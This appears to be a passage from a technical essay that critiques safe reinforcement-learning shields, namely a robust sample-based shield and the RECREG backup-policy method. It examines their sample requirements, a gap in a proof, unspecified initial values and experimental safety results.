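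A stricter confidence level reduces the danger by requiring more data. For the whole grid with an unknown graph, the shield needs 1,698 samples of each state-action pair before it rules out other outcomes, and the chance of missing the fatal one falls to 18 per cent. Setting p_min correctly at 0.001 raises the requirement to about 17,050. An action with two equally likely outcomes needs even more samples. Even for the single interval with p_min at 0.01, it needs more than 38,000 instead of 368, because the lower bounds of both outcomes have to be almost exact.

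### Six tasks in a simulator

The robust shield was tested on two versions each of three tasks: managing a data buffer for media streaming, crossing a grid with bombs, and playing Pacman. Before the agent was trained, the shield was built from between 10 and 20,000 simulator samples of every state-action pair. Leaving out details that did not affect safety reduced the number of pairs. Ignoring the coins in Pacman, for instance, left 4,624 states, but 20,000 samples per pair would still require 92 million simulated steps for each available action.

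The experiments compared four shields. One used the true probabilities, one treated the observed frequencies as exact, and two were robust, one with a known graph and one with an unknown graph. With few samples, the robust shields sometimes did not exist, as in the version of Pacman where the player can slip. Where they existed, they met the safety requirement by a margin but earned less reward. With more samples, their results approached those of the shield that used the true probabilities.

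The shield built on observed frequencies often earned high rewards, but with small and moderate samples it frequently broke the safety requirement. An accident that never occurred in the samples gets a probability of zero, as with the ghost moves that Jansen and colleagues counted.

The results agree with the theorem but are not a demanding test of it. Four of the six tasks allowed violations in up to half of all episodes. Each evaluation covered only 15 episodes, and by the Clopper-Pearson formula, seeing no violations in that many is compatible with a violation probability as high as 22 per cent. Averaging over training and three random seeds makes the evidence somewhat stronger.

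### A backup policy and a test for each action

Goodall and Belardinelli do not use a separate sampling phase. In their method, RECREG, the agent learns a task policy for earning reward and a backup policy solely for staying safe. Before each step, the shield estimates the probability of disaster if the agent takes the proposed action and then follows the backup policy from then on. If this probability is below the limit for that step, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise, it takes the backup policy's action. The limits for all the steps must add up to no more than the risk threshold.

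Their first theorem shows that the agent then respects the threshold if the backup policy does so from every starting state. The backup policy need not be the safest possible, and the task policy can be any policy.

The proof omits the risk that the backup policy incurs before the first task action. Suppose the threshold is 10 per cent and an episode has two steps, each with a limit of 5 per cent. The first step carries an unavoidable 9 per cent risk, so the shield rejects the task policy's choice and the backup policy acts. On the second step, the shield permits an action with a risk of 4.9 per cent. The total risk for the episode is 13.5 per cent, which exceeds the threshold. By the proof's reasoning, the total cannot exceed twice the threshold, so a designer can restore the guarantee by halving both the step limits and the risk allowed to the backup policy.

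The shield can estimate the probability of disaster in three ways. In exact mode, the designer supplies the transition probabilities. In model-based mode, the agent estimates the probabilities from its own visits and computes the risk over a limited number of steps. In model-free mode, it learns a table of risks directly, and the guarantee holds only in the limit. Both learning modes also require that an action's danger be detectable within the look-ahead.

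### Thirty-six million visits to each pair

The model-based guarantee applies once the agent has visited every pair a number of times of the order of

(H/ε′)² · S · log(A · S/δ)

where H is the look-ahead, ε′ the tolerated error in the risk, S the number of states, A the number of actions and δ the chance of failure. With a look-ahead of 10, a tolerance of 0.05, 100 states, four actions and δ at 0.05, this gives

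200² · 100 · log(8,000) ≈ 36 million

visits to each of 400 pairs, before any constant factor. That is more than 14 billion steps, or 166 days at 1,000 steps a second. The formula overstates what the proof needs, because it multiplies the number of states by the logarithm where the proof only adds them. The explicit bound in the appendix gives 6.3 million visits per pair, or 2.5 billion in all.

The experiments cannot have come close to meeting this requirement. For a bridge-crossing task with 400 states and five actions, the published settings (a look-ahead of 4 and a tolerance of 0.0005) would require about 38 billion visits to each state-action pair. The runs took between several minutes and several hours, and the task ran at about 1,000 steps a second at best. The experiments therefore show how RECREG behaves without its finite-data guarantee.

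### Starting values that the algorithm leaves open

Until the guarantee applies, the agent's behaviour depends on its tables' initial values. RECREG's pseudocode includes a step to initialise the tables and the transition estimates but gives no values. Only the convergence proof gives any, setting the backup policy's cost table to zero. In Goodall and Belardinelli's software documentation, the backup policy starts from a computed solution in exact mode and learns as it goes in the other two modes. The documentation gives no starting values either.

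The backup policy picks the action with the lowest estimated cost, and untried actions keep their initial estimate of 0, the lowest possible. In a state where the agent has found one slightly risky action and left another untried, the backup policy will choose the untried one, even if it is fatal. The agent may therefore do some of its most dangerous exploring when the shield switches to the backup policy for safety.

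The transition estimate for an untried state-action pair is zero divided by zero, which is undefined, so the programmer has to choose a value. If the program fills in zero for every next state, the computed risk is 0 and the shield permits the action. Assigning equal probability to every next state, as a pseudo-count of 1 does, makes the action look almost harmless in a large table. To treat the untried pair as dangerous, the programmer has to either mark it explicitly or use the Clopper-Pearson formula, which does so automatically.

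### Violations early and late in training

Goodall and Belardinelli warn that if the shield lets unsafe actions through early in training, the task policy may learn that those actions earn high rewards and keep proposing them. They therefore give every rejected action a value of zero in the task policy's table. They also found that safety was low in one grid task when the backup policy learned slowly.

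Their tables report safety only for the last 100 episodes of training, so they give no count of the early violations. The late figures already show what the missing knowledge costs. Each cell gives the share of safe episodes, followed by the reward:

| Task (required share of safe episodes) | Exact | Model-based | Model-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming (0.96) | 0.951 / −21.4 | 0.985 / −22.9 | 0.961 / −21.7 |
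| Bridge crossing (0.95) | 1.000 / 1.00 | 0.998 / 1.00 | 0.998 / 1.00 |
| Grid with bombs and medics (0.99) | 0.997 / 26.3 | 0.996 / 23.2 | 0.979 / 26.5 |
| Mini Pacman (0.99) | 0.997 / 1.00 | 0.984 / 0.06 | 0.894 / 0.91 |

The paper's environment description gives a looser requirement of 0.975 for the bomb grid, and the model-free version met it. In Mini Pacman, which has 8,124 states, the model-free agent still broke the rule in more than 10% of episodes, although the limit was 1%. The model-based agent came closer to the requirement but collected almost no food. With the true probabilities, the agent met the requirement and collected food. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute such shortfalls to the difficulty of exploring and estimating in larger state spaces.

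### A guarantee that needs the data it should protect

The difficulty common to both methods can be set out as an argument:

1. The shield can certify an action only after it has enough samples of that pair.
2. A pair yields samples only when something takes the action in that state.
3. Some untried actions are dangerous, and the samples are supposed to reveal which.
4. Until the samples exist, the guarantee does not cover taking the action.
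5. Whatever collects the samples must therefore take dangerous actions without the guarantee.

The argument applies in full to RECREG's model-based mode. Its theorem requires visits to every state-action pair, including those that a correct shield would block. If an action causes a crash one time in five, taking it 6.3 million times causes about 1.25 million crashes. If the shield learns to block the action sooner, the visits stop and the theorem's condition is never met.

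The robust shield's guarantee always holds, because the shield treats any untried state-action pair as fatal and blocks it. Without enough samples, this leaves the agent unable to do anything useful. The theorem does not strictly require samples of every pair. A well-sampled safe route is enough for a shield to exist, and everything else can stay blocked, but someone has to sample that route first. The paper's promise of safety "both during learning and execution" holds for learning behind the shield but not for the sampling that comes before it.

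### Who collects the samples

The robust shield's experiments use a simulator, where crashes do no harm. This solves the problem provided the simulator is accurate. The intervals account for sampling error but not for errors in the simulator itself. Suppose the simulated robot slips 1 per cent of the time and the real one 5 per cent. After 20,000 simulated samples, a single 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.9 to 1.1 per cent, which excludes the real rate, and more samples would narrow the interval around the simulator's rate.

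Goodall and Belardinelli criticise earlier theoretical work for assuming a perfect model that can be queried from any state, because ordinary reinforcement learning does not provide one. The robust shield's experiments need a simulator that can sample every state-action pair, which is nearly the same requirement, and Belardinelli co-wrote both papers.

Data from earlier operation is the other suggested source of samples for the robust shield, and in that case somebody else has already taken the risks. If careful operators produced the records, the agent will have many samples of cautious actions and few of anything else. An action that the operators tried ten times without an accident still has an upper bound of 0.31 at best, so the shield will probably block it. The agent stays safe but can do little that the operators did not do. The data will also make fatal actions look harmless if the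 logs of wrecked machines were lost with the machines.

Galesloot and colleagues, who work with such records, say that guaranteeing a clear improvement on an existing policy takes a prohibitively large number of samples of each state-action pair. They point out that falling back on the existing policy where data are scarce is safe only if that policy was already safe. Their shield needs the transition graph as well as the records.

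RECREG's first theorem offers an alternative condition, that the backup policy is good enough from the start. But in the two learning modes, the agent has to learn that policy too, so the condition is not guaranteed to hold in the first episode. In Goodall and Belardinelli's earlier *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026), the backup policy must be able to return the agent, within a set number of steps, to a region already established as safe. The designer has to supply this region as a safe seed.

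Even with a proven backup policy, a shield must determine whether an untried action will lead to a state that the policy can handle. This depends on transition probabilities that the shield lacks. The earlier method predicts them with a Gaussian process, which assumes, as in SafeMDP, that similar situations have similar outcomes.

Without such an assumption, the agent can still explore by using the difference between the threshold and the backup policy's risk. Suppose the threshold is 5 per cent and the designer knows that the backup policy's risk is 1 per cent. The mixing rule for safe baselines then lets the agent try a potentially fatal action in about one episode in 25. At one visit per episode, the 4,600 samples in the robust shield's example would take about 114,000 episodes for a single state-action pair, and RECREG's 6.3 million samples would take 155 million. If the action is fatal,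 the first visit wrecks the machine without breaking the guarantee, because the guarantee allows a disaster in one episode in 20.
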